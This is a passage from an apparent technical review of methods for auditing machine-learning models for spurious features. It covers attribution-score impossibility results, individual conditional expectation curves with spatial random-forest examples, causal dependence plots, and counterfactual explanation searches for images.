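The paper includes spurious features as one of its applications. Its formal definition tests whether the output stays the same for every value of feature *j* within a distance δ of the current value, with the other features fixed. The printed formula requires the output to be zero across that range, but the accompanying text describes an output that doesn't change, which is what an auditor needs. The definition covers reliance near one input, not whether the feature's association with the label will hold elsewhere, so someone still has to judge from outside knowledge that the feature is spurious.

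### Do trained models behave this badly?

Because a worst-case theorem might describe functions that training never produces, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on models trained on eight datasets. They plotted ROC curves, which show the share of real cases a rule detects against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags as its threshold changes. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal that guessing produces. The paper doesn't report the areas under the curves, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing the exceptions were.

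The results from OSCAR don't contradict this, because they don't rely on a single score as proof. They came from comparing three models over a whole dataset and then altering the audited model's internal features.

The theorem shows how little completeness and linearity guarantee. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both properties, so some accounts make the theorem sound broader than it is, such as Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not cover the conditional version of SHAP, but an auditor cannot rely on that version either, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

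Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They correctly give 0 for the capped ramp and −4 for the hump. But they describe only the effect of an infinitesimal change, so you can't tell from the 0 that the capped ramp's score falls once *t* drops below 0.8. Gradients can also be dominated by ripples too small to matter. The function *t* + 0.001 sin(5000*t*) stays within 0.001 of the straight line, yet its slope varies between −4 and 6.

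Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, generalise this point. Suppose an auditor knows what type of model it is, its score at one input, and the explanation for that score. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the score alone would have allowed. This is a low bar, and common methods still fail it when the model can be arbitrarily complex:

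- Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on how steep the functions can be. They become informative with a further limit on how quickly the slope can change.
- Interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. The failure persists in models that simply add up one tree per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

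The result for trees holds because the SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average score and on its scores at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can enclose any finite sample of points that share no value with the input in regions so small that they contain no point that does. Its predictions on the sample can then take any values without affecting the SHAP values. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ end regions, which limits how many points it can isolate this way.

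Günther and colleagues prove that these failures remain for any finite number of explanations, which casts doubt on the common practice of averaging SHAP values over a dataset. The proofs cover tabular data and concern what a user can exclude with certainty, so they leave open whether many explanations could make a conclusion probable. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations are useful for debugging, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. That roughly describes the situation of an auditor looking for possible spurious features, but not of one who wants to clear a model for use in a hospital.

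### When scores do follow the slope

For models that are nearly linear, there is a more encouraging result. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to unused features, and respond only moderately to small changes in the model. For *n* features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attributions equal the gradient multiplied by (*x* − *x′*), plus a remainder no larger than

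*L* × *n* × *M* / 2

Here *M* is the model's greatest curvature, and *L* limits how strongly the attributions respond to a change in the model. A straight line has *M* = 0, so its attribution is exactly its slope times the change in the feature. For the hump, *M* = 8 and *L* = 2, so the bound allows a gap of up to 8. The actual gap is 4, because the attribution is 0 and the slope-based value is −4. The bound grows with the number of features, so for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values it guarantees very little unless the model is almost perfectly linear.

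Smoothness alone does not make attribution scores reliable. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends known failures of SHAP to regression models with limited steepness and to infinitely differentiable models. The hump shows how these failures are compatible with the bound above. It has derivatives of every order and its slope never exceeds 4 in size, but it bends too much for its attribution to indicate its slope.

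### Replies and related results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that score groups of features instead of single ones, gives the most direct reply. In an appendix, it calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. This understates the result, since even the capped ramp, which has only two straight pieces, makes a score of 1 ambiguous.

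The reply's own example is more troubling because it doesn't rely on complexity. Take a model that multiplies two features, *x*₁*x*₂, at the input (1, 1). Setting either feature or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. To predict all three effects, the two features' scores would each have to be 1 and still add up to 1, which is impossible. Giving the pair a single score of 1 solves this, because removing any part of the pair lowers the output by 1. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that suitable groups of features can achieve zero error for any polynomial, given one group for each distinct set of features that the polynomial multiplies together.

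It also conjectures, from calculations with up to 20 features, that the total error of single-feature scores grows exponentially with the number of features in the product. The total is summed over every possible set of deletions. Each added feature doubles the number of sets but multiplies the fitted total error by only about 1.94, so the average error per set falls slightly. At 20 features the average is about 0.18, in a model whose output is 0 or 1. Single-feature scores are therefore inaccurate for such a model but not useless. The reply also criticizes the paper that presents the theorem for suggesting no way forward, but that paper proposes querying the model directly.

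Another impossibility result applies when features carry almost the same information. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features, as the two horse classifiers did with the source tag. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does. This instability reflects real differences between models, so it is not a defect for someone auditing one finished model, but the developer has to repeat the audit after retraining.

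An attribution score can correctly show that a model relies on a feature without showing that the feature is a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose that coyotes are paler than bobcats and that a classifier measures an animal's brightness. A good model might subtract the brightness of the background to correct for lighting. The background then gets a non-zero attribution although it predicts nothing about the species by itself. It would be a mistake to treat this reliance on the background as a shortcut, so the auditor has to find out what the model uses the background for.

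### What to report with a score

If a score means nothing without its assumptions, an audit report has to state them. Sarpong and Commey reduce the differences between attribution methods to five choices:

| Choice | Question the report should answer | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the prediction compared with? | Integrated gradients |
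| Path | By what route does the baseline turn into the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as close to the input? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | LRP |

These choices have large effects in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Stating the choices helps readers understand why two scores disagree, but neither score proves that the model relies on a feature.

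An attribution score can prove that a feature is used or ignored only when combined with additional facts about the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplying these facts on a card attached to each explanation. For SHAP, the card presents several explanations to show the user how stable they are, and adds information on whether the scores connect to the prediction. This last part works only if the features don't interact strongly. The provider, not the user, has to state which conclusions are valid.

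### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This also needs an assumption, such as a limit on how steeply the score can change, because otherwise a narrow spike could fall between the inputs the auditor tries. Suppose that the score can't change by more than 4 per unit of *t*, and that the auditor wants to catch any change of 0.1 or more between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. Evaluating the model at 26 points, 0.04 apart, is guaranteed to reveal such a change. Every value of *t* is within 0.02 of an evaluated point, where the score can differ by at most 0.08, so a change of 0.1 would still measure at least 0.02 there. The hump satisfies the same limit, but its attribution is still zero.

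The number of model evaluations needed rises quickly when the auditor has to vary many features together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features. That figure is too low if the largest change lies at the edge of the range the auditor searches. The auditor can then search only one side of it along each feature, which can cut the chance of landing near it by a factor of up to 2¹⁰ and raise the number of evaluations to more than 20 million. Direct querying is therefore most practical when the auditor already suspects one feature and can vary it alone, as in an ICE curve.

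## What do individual conditional expectation curves reveal about location and other single features?

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how a model's prediction for one example changes as one feature varies. The curves directly measure the model's reliance on that feature. Drawing them only requires running the model, so an outside auditor can use them on any kind of model.

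### How to draw the curves

Write *v* for a value of the suspected feature and *xᵢ* for all the other features of example *i*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take one example and keep its other features as they are.
2. Replace the suspected feature with each value it takes anywhere in the data, and run the model on each altered copy.
3. Plot the predictions *f*(*v*, *xᵢ*) against *v*, join them into a curve, and mark the point where *v* is the example's real value.
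4. Repeat for the other examples, which gives one curve for each.

Computing curves for 1,000 examples can take a million runs of the model if each curve uses every value of the feature in the data. Molnar's textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* uses a grid of values instead. With 20 grid values, the same 1,000 curves take 20,000 runs.

The average of the curves is an older tool called partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001:

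PD(*v*) = [ *f*(*v*, *x*₁) + … + *f*(*v*, *x_N*) ] / *N*

Some software uses the name "partial dependence plot" for both individual and average curves. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program that calls the curve for a single example a partial dependence plot and the average a global partial dependence plot, so an auditor should check which one a plot shows.

Goldstein and colleagues add two variants. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point *v\**, usually the lowest or highest value in the data, and plots *f*(*v*, *xᵢ*) − *f*(*v\**, *xᵢ*). All the curves are then zero at *v\**, which makes it easier to compare the feature's effect on examples with very different predictions. A derivative ICE plot smooths each curve and shows its slope at every value of *v*, often with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath.

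The variants help to detect interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If the suspected feature doesn't interact with the rest, the model has the form *g*(*v*) + *h*(*xᵢ*). The ICE curves are then parallel, and the centred curves coincide, as do the derivative curves. If the ICE curves aren't parallel, colouring them by a second feature can help identify which feature interacts with the suspected one.

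### The small model, by day and by night

The small model of bobcats and coyotes computes *s* = *a* + 3*b* and predicts the sign of *s*. Suppose an auditor can vary the background *b* continuously from −1 to +1. An image with *a* = +1 has the curve 1 + 3*b*, which rises from −2 to 4 and crosses zero at *b* = −1/3. For *a* = −1, the curve is −1 + 3*b*, which rises from −4 to 2 and crosses zero at *b* = +1/3. The curves are parallel lines of slope 3, and both cross zero, so changing the background can change the prediction for every image.

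For the animal evidence, by contrast, as *a* goes from −1 to +1, the score rises from 2 to 4 if *b* = +1, and from −4 to −2 if *b* = −1. Neither curve crosses zero, which confirms that the animal can't change the prediction in any real image. It could change the prediction only if *b* were between −1/3 and +1/3, and the training data have no such backgrounds.

The table compares this model with two others. The second is the harmless model from the discussion of attribution scores, which ignores the background in real images. The third has the score 2*bt*, where *t* is +1 by day and −1 by night, and day and night are equally common. Training might produce such a model if bobcats mostly appeared in one kind of scenery by day and in the other by night.

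| Score | ICE curves for the background | Partial dependence | Does swapping *b* = −1 and *b* = +1 change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + 3*b* | Parallel lines of slope 3 | 3*b* | Always |
| *a* + 3*b*² − 3 | Parallel U-shapes with ends at equal height | 3*b*² − 3 | Never |
| 2*bt* | Lines of slope +2 by day and −2 by night | 0 everywhere | Always |

In the third model, the background decides every prediction, but the day and night curves cancel out when averaged. The partial dependence curve is therefore flat, and an auditor would conclude from it that the background doesn't matter. The individual curves reveal the effect because they form an obvious X.

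Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data in which the outcome rises or falls with one feature at a slope of 5, depending on whether another feature is positive or negative. They trained boosted decision trees on 1,000 examples. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

The same thing happened with data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Partial dependence showed no difference between the treatments, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the model's predicted score by −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, almost 20% of the range in the data. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

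An audit should therefore summarise the curves so that opposite effects don't cancel. One option is the average absolute change. Another is the flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted class changes when the auditor swaps the suspected feature. The flip rate is 100% for the first and third models and 0% for the second. The full height of a curve is a worse summary because it includes the 3-unit dip in the second model's U-shaped curves, which occurs at backgrounds that no real image has.

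### Location as a column in a table

Tabular data often has separate columns for location, such as latitude, longitude or a hospital code. An auditor can vary one of these and leave the rest of the record unchanged. In a camera-trap picture, by contrast, nothing marks which pixels show the location.

Hospital codes have no natural order, so the plot should show a separate point or bar for each code. If a patient's predicted risk changes when only the code changes, the model relies on the code. The plot has no point for a hospital that supplied no training data, so the auditor also has to find out how the software handles new codes. The auditor should check identification numbers the same way, since they can reveal the hospital if each hospital issues its own block of numbers. The What-If Tool omits its plots for columns where every value is unique, so the auditor may have to create these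 plots manually.

### Random forests and geolocation

*Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications* (Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on location columns. The researchers used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to map a research forest near Marburg in Germany. One task was to classify each square metre as one of ten kinds of land cover, such as beech, grassland or water, using about 185,000 training pixels from areas the researchers had outlined by hand. The other was to predict the leaf area index, roughly the number of layers of leaves above the ground, from 824 pixels in 11 separate clusters. The inputs included colours from aerial or satellite images, elevation, slope, latitude and longitude.

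The researchers tested each forest by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Random cross-validation assigns pixels to the parts at random, so most test pixels have close neighbours in the training data. This makes it similar to a held-out test. Spatial cross-validation leaves out a whole block of the map or cluster, which is closer to an external test.

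They also compared ways of choosing features. Forward selection starts with the best pair and keeps adding whichever feature most improves the cross-validation score. They ran it with both kinds of cross-validation. In the table, land cover scores are kappa values, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Leaf area scores are typical errors, so lower is better.

| Features in the forest | Land cover: random test | Land cover: spatial test | Leaf area: random test | Leaf area: spatial test |
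|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | above 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Selected with random cross-validation | above 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| Selected with spatial cross-validation | 0.87 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.20 |

For land cover, in the second row, feature selection with random cross-validation kept latitude, longitude, elevation and the direction the slope faces, and dropped every colour feature. The resulting random forest correctly classified nearly every pixel near its training pixels with no information about what the ground looked like. In new blocks, it was only slightly better than chance.

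Selection with spatial cross-validation removed the coordinates and elevation, but this raised the land cover forest's kappa in new blocks only from 0.55 to 0.56. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same blocks to choose the features and to score the result. Reliance on location therefore explains why the random test was so misleading, but removing the location features did little to improve accuracy elsewhere. Part of the error for leaf area has a different cause, which is that one cluster had higher values than all the others, so a forest trained without it had no such values in its training data.

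The maps differed much more than the scores. With all the features, the land cover model predicted a straight boundary between beech and grassland that isn't in the aerial photograph, labelled low-lying fields as water, and predicted a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground in the forest. The straight lines disappeared after spatial selection. A developer who compared only the scores, 0.55 and 0.56, would have thought the two models about equally good.

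Latitude, longitude and elevation were at the top of the random forests' own importance rankings. This was a warning sign, but recursive elimination, a standard method of simplifying models, keeps high-ranked features because it drops the lowest-ranked ones first. Here it dropped nothing for land cover and only the blue band for leaf area.

### What a curve for longitude would look like

Meyer and colleagues used spatial cross-validation and feature selection rather than ICE curves, but the straight lines on their maps suggest what ICE curves would have shown. Suppose two equally large clusters of forest plots lie 1 km and 2 km east of the edge of the map, with average leaf area indices of 5 and 3. A decision tree can separate them with a single threshold at 1.5 km. Suppose it then adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on the plot's colour.

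The ICE curve for a plot of the first colour stays at 5.5 up to 1.5 km, then drops to 3.5 and stays there. The curve for the other colour drops from 4.5 to 2.5 at the same place. Moving a plot 400 m on one side of the threshold doesn't change the prediction, but moving it 2 m across the threshold lowers the prediction by two layers of leaves. It is hard to think of a natural reason for this step, which would appear on a map as a straight north–south line. A real random forest averages hundreds of trees with different thresholds, so its curves would have more and smaller steps.

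If there are many features to check, comparing predictions at a few values of each feature can replace the full curve. *Variable importance measure for spatial machine learning models* (2024) proposes fixing a feature at different quantiles and comparing the predictions for each data point. Here the lower and upper quartiles of longitude lie in different clusters, so the predictions differ by 2 for every plot.

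The right-hand end of the curve is flat because every location east of the training sites is on the same side of every longitude threshold. A plot 50 km to the east therefore gets the same longitude effect as the eastern cluster, so the flat stretch doesn't mean that the model ignores longitude there. Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, identify this as a reason why coordinates don't transfer to new areas, since the forest uses samples from the edge of the training area, however far away they are.

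### When coordinates are useful

An ICE curve can show that a model relies on longitude, but not whether this will do harm. Milà and colleagues tested this by fitting 12,800 random forests to simulated landscapes, with and without coordinates or related distance measures. The forests without location features always did better in a new area. Inside the sampled area, location features could help if the samples were evenly or randomly spread and the other features had missed some spatial pattern. They were usually useless or harmful if the samples were clustered. Random cross-validation tended to favour location features even where they did harm.

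The same paper gives a real example of each outcome, from Spain. The 195 weather stations were well spread, and a model of air temperature that used only elevation and location did almost as well as one with a full set of features. The 124 stations measuring fine-particle pollution were clustered. In random cross-validation, location appeared to greatly improve a simple pollution model, but in a test designed to match the places on the final map, the model had almost no predictive value with or without location. Longitude is therefore spurious for some uses of a model and reasonable for others.

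Researchers still disagree about how to test spatial models. *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (2023) describes two opposing views. Meyer and colleagues claim that spatial cross-validation is essential, while Wadoux and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that such methods "have no theoretical underpinning" and should not be used to assess the accuracy of maps. Both groups can be right because they have different uses in mind. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports that random cross-validation suits training points spread randomly over the area to be mapped, and that spatial cross-validation is better suited to extrapolation. Researchers have not yet agreed on a method for the common case without an independent random sample of that area.

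In *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning*, Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting the test to the intended use by choosing a split in which test points are about as far from the training points as the places where the model will make predictions are. They also recommend masking any part of the map where the inputs are too unlike the training data, which puts it outside the model's "area of applicability". It is still unclear whether to measure distance on the ground or between feature values, and no widely used Python package computes the area of applicability. Hanna Meyer co-authored both this paper and the Spanish study, so the three are not fully independent.

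These tests require the developer to know where people will use the model, whereas an ICE curve for longitude does not.

### Impossible inputs

The main weakness of ICE curves is that computing them can involve running the model on inputs that make no sense. Molnar points out that some points on the curve may be invalid if the suspected feature is correlated with others. For example, if you move a valley plot to the longitude of a hilltop and keep its elevation, you get a place that doesn't exist. Sometimes the inputs are arithmetically impossible, as when a country's GDP changes but its population and GDP per person stay fixed.

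Goldstein and colleagues show how a model can behave in such regions. They simulated two features that were never both positive and trained a random forest to predict an outcome that depended on both. The forest's ICE curves continued into the empty region and rose there roughly as they did where there were data. Another learning algorithm might have produced a different shape. In a neural network that rated Portuguese white wines, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased, then started to rise at pH values that no low-alcohol wines in the data had. Marking each example's real value on its curve helps the auditor see where the data end.

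For an audit, it matters whether a combination of feature values is impossible or just missing from the training data. If every bobcat in the training set stood on rock, a bobcat on grass would be far from the data, but one could still appear at a new site. An auditor who discarded every unfamiliar combination would lose the cases most likely to reveal a shortcut.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu published in 2020, avoid most unrealistic combinations by changing the feature only slightly. The method divides the feature's range into intervals. For each example, it runs the model with the feature set to the lower and upper edges of the example's interval, and takes the difference between the two predictions. It averages these differences within each interval, then keeps a running total of the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. A plot in a valley is therefore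 moved only a short way east or west, to where its elevation is still plausible.

ALE has two drawbacks for this kind of audit. It averages over examples, so with the score 2*bt* the day and night effects cancel again and the ALE curve is flat. Also, the moves are not small if the data are clustered. In the example with two clusters, some interval must span the empty kilometre between them, where the threshold lies.

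Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, let the other features change realistically instead of holding them fixed. The auditor supplies a causal model of how the input features affect one another. For each example and each value of the suspected feature, the method uses the causal model to work out what the other features would have been, then runs the predictive model on the result.

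Their main example predicts a graduate's salary *S* from parental income *P* and school funding *F*. Leaving out random noise, the relationships are

*F* = 2*P*³ and *S* = *F* − *P*²

Suppose a model has learned the second formula exactly and *P* rises from 0.5 to 1. An ICE curve holds *F* fixed, so the prediction falls by 0.75. If *F* responds to *P*, it rises from 0.25 to 2, and the prediction rises by 1. Both results are correct, but the ICE curve excludes the effect that *P* has through *F*. The same reversal occurred with real measurements of proteins in human cells. A model's prediction fell as one protein increased with the others fixed, but rose when the proteins that depend on it could respond.

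Loftus and colleagues also prove that ICE curves are a special case of their causal dependence plots, in which every feature that would have responded to the change is reset to its original value. This is the definition of reliance, so ICE curves are the right tool for finding out what a model relies on. A causal dependence plot is better for predicting what will happen when a real change in one feature also changes others, as when an ecologist moves a camera. But the plot depends on the auditor's causal model and can be misleading if that model is wrong. They suggest drawing the range of curves from several plausible causal models.

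A simpler remedy for location is to vary its features together, which the ICE algorithm allows. An auditor can replace a record's latitude, longitude, elevation and site code at once with those of another real site. This avoids testing the model on places that don't exist. It also catches reliance on columns that duplicate each other, such as a site's code and its coordinates. Single-feature curves can miss this reliance, as can occlusion.

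### Varying a property of an image

A photograph has no column for background brightness, and varying one pixel at a time would reveal very little. The What-If Tool draws no such plots for images at all. But an auditor can create the missing feature by writing an editing rule with a single adjustable setting *z*, and then plot

*f*(image edited with setting *z*)

against *z*. Loftus and colleagues describe the general idea as a causal bridge, which connects a model to a variable that affects its inputs without being one of them. They developed it for tabular data and leave other kinds to future work, but an editing rule is a causal model of a very simple kind.

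For background brightness, the auditor outlines the animal, multiplies every pixel outside the outline by *z*, and runs the classifier for values of *z* from, say, 0.5 to 1.5. If the small model's *b* were brightness, the curve would show that the model labels a clear picture of a bobcat "coyote" once *b* falls below −1/3. A saliency map can't provide such a threshold. Fading a watermark from full strength to nothing can help show whether its presence or its boldness matters more. If the score stays level until the mark has almost vanished, presence probably matters more, while a steady decline suggests that boldness does.

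Editing an image can change more than the auditor intended. Multiplying a pixel value of 200 by 1.5 gives 300, which exceeds the usual maximum of 255, so bright areas turn plain white and lose their texture. The outline may also leave a visible edge around the animal. Keeping *z* within the range of brightness found in real pictures helps, as does making the same change to the animal alone for comparison.

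*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a cruder version of such a test. The researchers had noticed that visual explanations for school buses preserved the colour yellow, so they swapped the colour channels of the ImageNet validation images. In 80 classes, the network then misclassified at least 75% of the images it had previously classified correctly. This shows strong reliance on colour, although some errors may have occurred because the edited images looked unnatural. It doesn't show that colour is spurious, since yellow is a sensible clue to a school bus. The researchers knew to test colour because of those visual explanations, whereas an ICE curve can only test a feature that somebody has already named.

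## What do counterfactual explanations reveal that the other methods miss?

An auditor can search for a counterfactual explanation without naming a feature in advance, because the search looks for any edit to the input that changes the prediction. The result is another input, such as an edited photograph, so it can show what a cue looks like as well as where it is. If a watermark is fainter in the counterfactual but still visible, its boldness probably affects the prediction, which a heatmap can't show.

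### The search objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. To find such a statement for an input *x*, the auditor picks a target prediction *y′*, and the search looks for the altered input *x′* that minimises

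λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term is small when the prediction is close to the target, and the distance *d* is small when the altered input is close to the original. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. In practice, the search starts with a low λ and raises it until the prediction is close enough to the target. Unlike training, the search adjusts the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

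The distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest is

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much the feature usually varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in age. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone.

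To find a counterfactual explanation, the auditor chooses a target prediction and searches for a change to the input that produces it, whereas in an intervention test the auditor chooses the change and measures the resulting prediction. Researchers often call the results of both procedures "counterfactuals", so it helps to check which one a paper used.

### The small model and the smallest change of class

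The small model's score is *s* = *a* + 3*b*, so an image with *a* = *b* = +1 scores 4 and gets the label "bobcat". Changing the animal to −1 lowers the score to 2, which is still positive, so the label stays the same. Changing the background to −1 instead lowers the score to −2, and the label becomes "coyote". Changing both also produces "coyote", but the smallest change that does so is to the background alone. This shows the model's reliance on the background more clearly than the attributions of 1 for the animal and 3 for the background.

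The full objective gives the same answer if the features can vary continuously. Suppose the target score is −2. At λ = 0.02 the search leaves the image unchanged, because any change would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the prediction term. At λ = 0.05 it lowers *b* to 0.11, for a score of 1.33. At λ = 0.1 it lowers *b* to −0.44, the score falls to −0.33 and the class changes. The search never changes the animal, because the same change in the background moves the score three times as far. With squared distances it would change both features, and the nearest point with a score of zero would be *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.2, which is harder to interpret.

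But a continuous search can wrongly flag a harmless model. The harmless model from earlier, with the score *a* + 3*b*² − 3, ignores the background in real images. At *a* = *b* = +1, lowering *b* to 0.81 is enough to make its score negative, so the search would flag the background, even though no real image has *b* = 0.81. If the search can use only real values of *a* and *b*, it has to change the animal, which is the correct result for this model.

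A counterfactual search can also miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature. For example, a model might score images as 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* represents the animal and *b* the background, and predict the class from the sign of the score. When *a* = *b* = +1, the score is 5. Changing the animal to −1 lowers the score to −1 and changes the class, while changing the background to −1 lowers it only to 1. A search for the smallest change that alters the class therefore returns the animal, even though the background moves the score by 4 and would decide the prediction for a half-hidden animal with *a* = 0.5.

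Wachter and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For both black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. An auditor who had looked only at the white students might have thought that the network ignored race. A counterfactual that changes a feature is evidence that the prediction depends on that feature, but the prediction may also depend on features the counterfactual leaves unchanged.

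The counterfactuals also depended on the choice of distance. With plain squared distances, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, because they vary over a smaller range than exam scores, and it produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. The search did not change the earlier grades when it used the weighted distance above.

### Why a search over pixels finds noise

Restricting the search to realistic inputs is much harder for photographs, because almost no combination of pixel values looks like a photograph. Suppose a linear model takes 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 as input, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can lower the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. This is as large as the effect of switching the background in the small model, but nobody would see the change.

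Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues point out that the algorithms for finding them solve essentially the same problem as a counterfactual search. The resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They show an auditor that the model is fragile, but not which visible feature it relies on.

The usual remedy is to combine the search with a generative model, which has learned what real images of a certain kind look like. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) did this for photographs of the retina in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. They added noise to a photograph, stopping halfway to complete noise, and had the model restore it. At each step of the restoration, the classifier's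 gradient pushed the image towards the target class, such as "diseased", and a distance penalty kept it close to the original.

An ordinary classifier's gradients can produce a picture that looks almost unchanged, so the researchers trained a second classifier to resist adversarial perturbations. Its gradients correspond better to visible signs of disease, but it is less accurate, so they restricted its gradients to within a limited angle of the ordinary classifier's. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers couldn't tell the resulting retinal photographs from real ones, though they could identify generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Using a second classifier is a drawback in an audit because the picture may partly reflect the features that classifier relies on rather than those the audited model relies on.

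### Realistic pictures can still mislead

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on image quality and on keeping changes small. A classifier's score can have small local fluctuations even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change may exploit one of these instead of the feature that usually drives the prediction. The paper also argues that if a model relies on the background, a poor-quality image that exposes this is more useful than a high-quality one that doesn't.

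SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer) trains a copy of the classifier with a smoother score and uses the copy's gradients to edit the image until the original classifier changes its prediction. A diffusion model keeps the image realistic, and SCE then restores the original pixels wherever a change isn't needed. After finding one counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes it used and searches for a different one.

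They tested it on simple images of a square on a plain background. The task depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlated with it in training, and the classifier learned to use the background. The table compares SCE with three other diffusion methods, including FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. The last column compares how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the background dominated the classifier's decision, so 100% is ideal.

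| Method | Images for which it changed the class | Background changes found |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| SCE | 100% | 103.9% |

An auditor using one of the older methods would probably have missed the problem, even though the classifier relied on the most noticeable feature in the picture. Without its smoothing, SCE changed the predicted class for only 2% of images.

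SCE did less well with lymph-node tissue, where the training data linked the diagnosis to the hospital. It changed the class for 53% of images, fewer than any other method. All of those changes also worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier, compared with 29–60% for the other methods, which suggests that they were not exploiting ripples. But this check favours SCE, because SCE uses a copy in its search. The result for the squares is better evidence, since the researchers knew which feature dominated.

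One input has many counterfactuals, and blocking earlier changes helps to find more of them. For a classifier that recognised blond hair, one of SCE's counterfactuals darkened the hair and another made the face look more masculine. An auditor who saw only the darker hair would have thought the classifier sound. SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image, so an auditor can't be sure that no others exist.

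### Reading counterfactuals with other classifiers

Somebody still has to look at each counterfactual image and decide what has changed. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) automate this in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* by running other classifiers on the counterfactual. If a counterfactual that lowers the "waterbird" score also lowers the score of a classifier for water, the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

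To make the pictures, they use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers *z* and then reconstructs it. Changing *z* slightly usually gives another plausible image. The method works as follows:

1. Compress the image to *z*, reconstruct it as *D*(*z*), and record the score of the audited classifier, *f*(*D*(*z*)).
2. Move *z* in the direction that lowers this score fastest, to *z′* = *z* − λ ∂*f*(*D*(*z*))/∂*z*.
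3. Increase λ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.
4. Run a second classifier *g* on both reconstructions and compute

relative change = [*g*(*D*(*z′*)) − *g*(*D*(*z*))] / [*f*(*D*(*z′*)) − *f*(*D*(*z*))]

A value of 1 means both scores changed equally, 0 means the second score didn't change, and a negative value means they moved in opposite directions.

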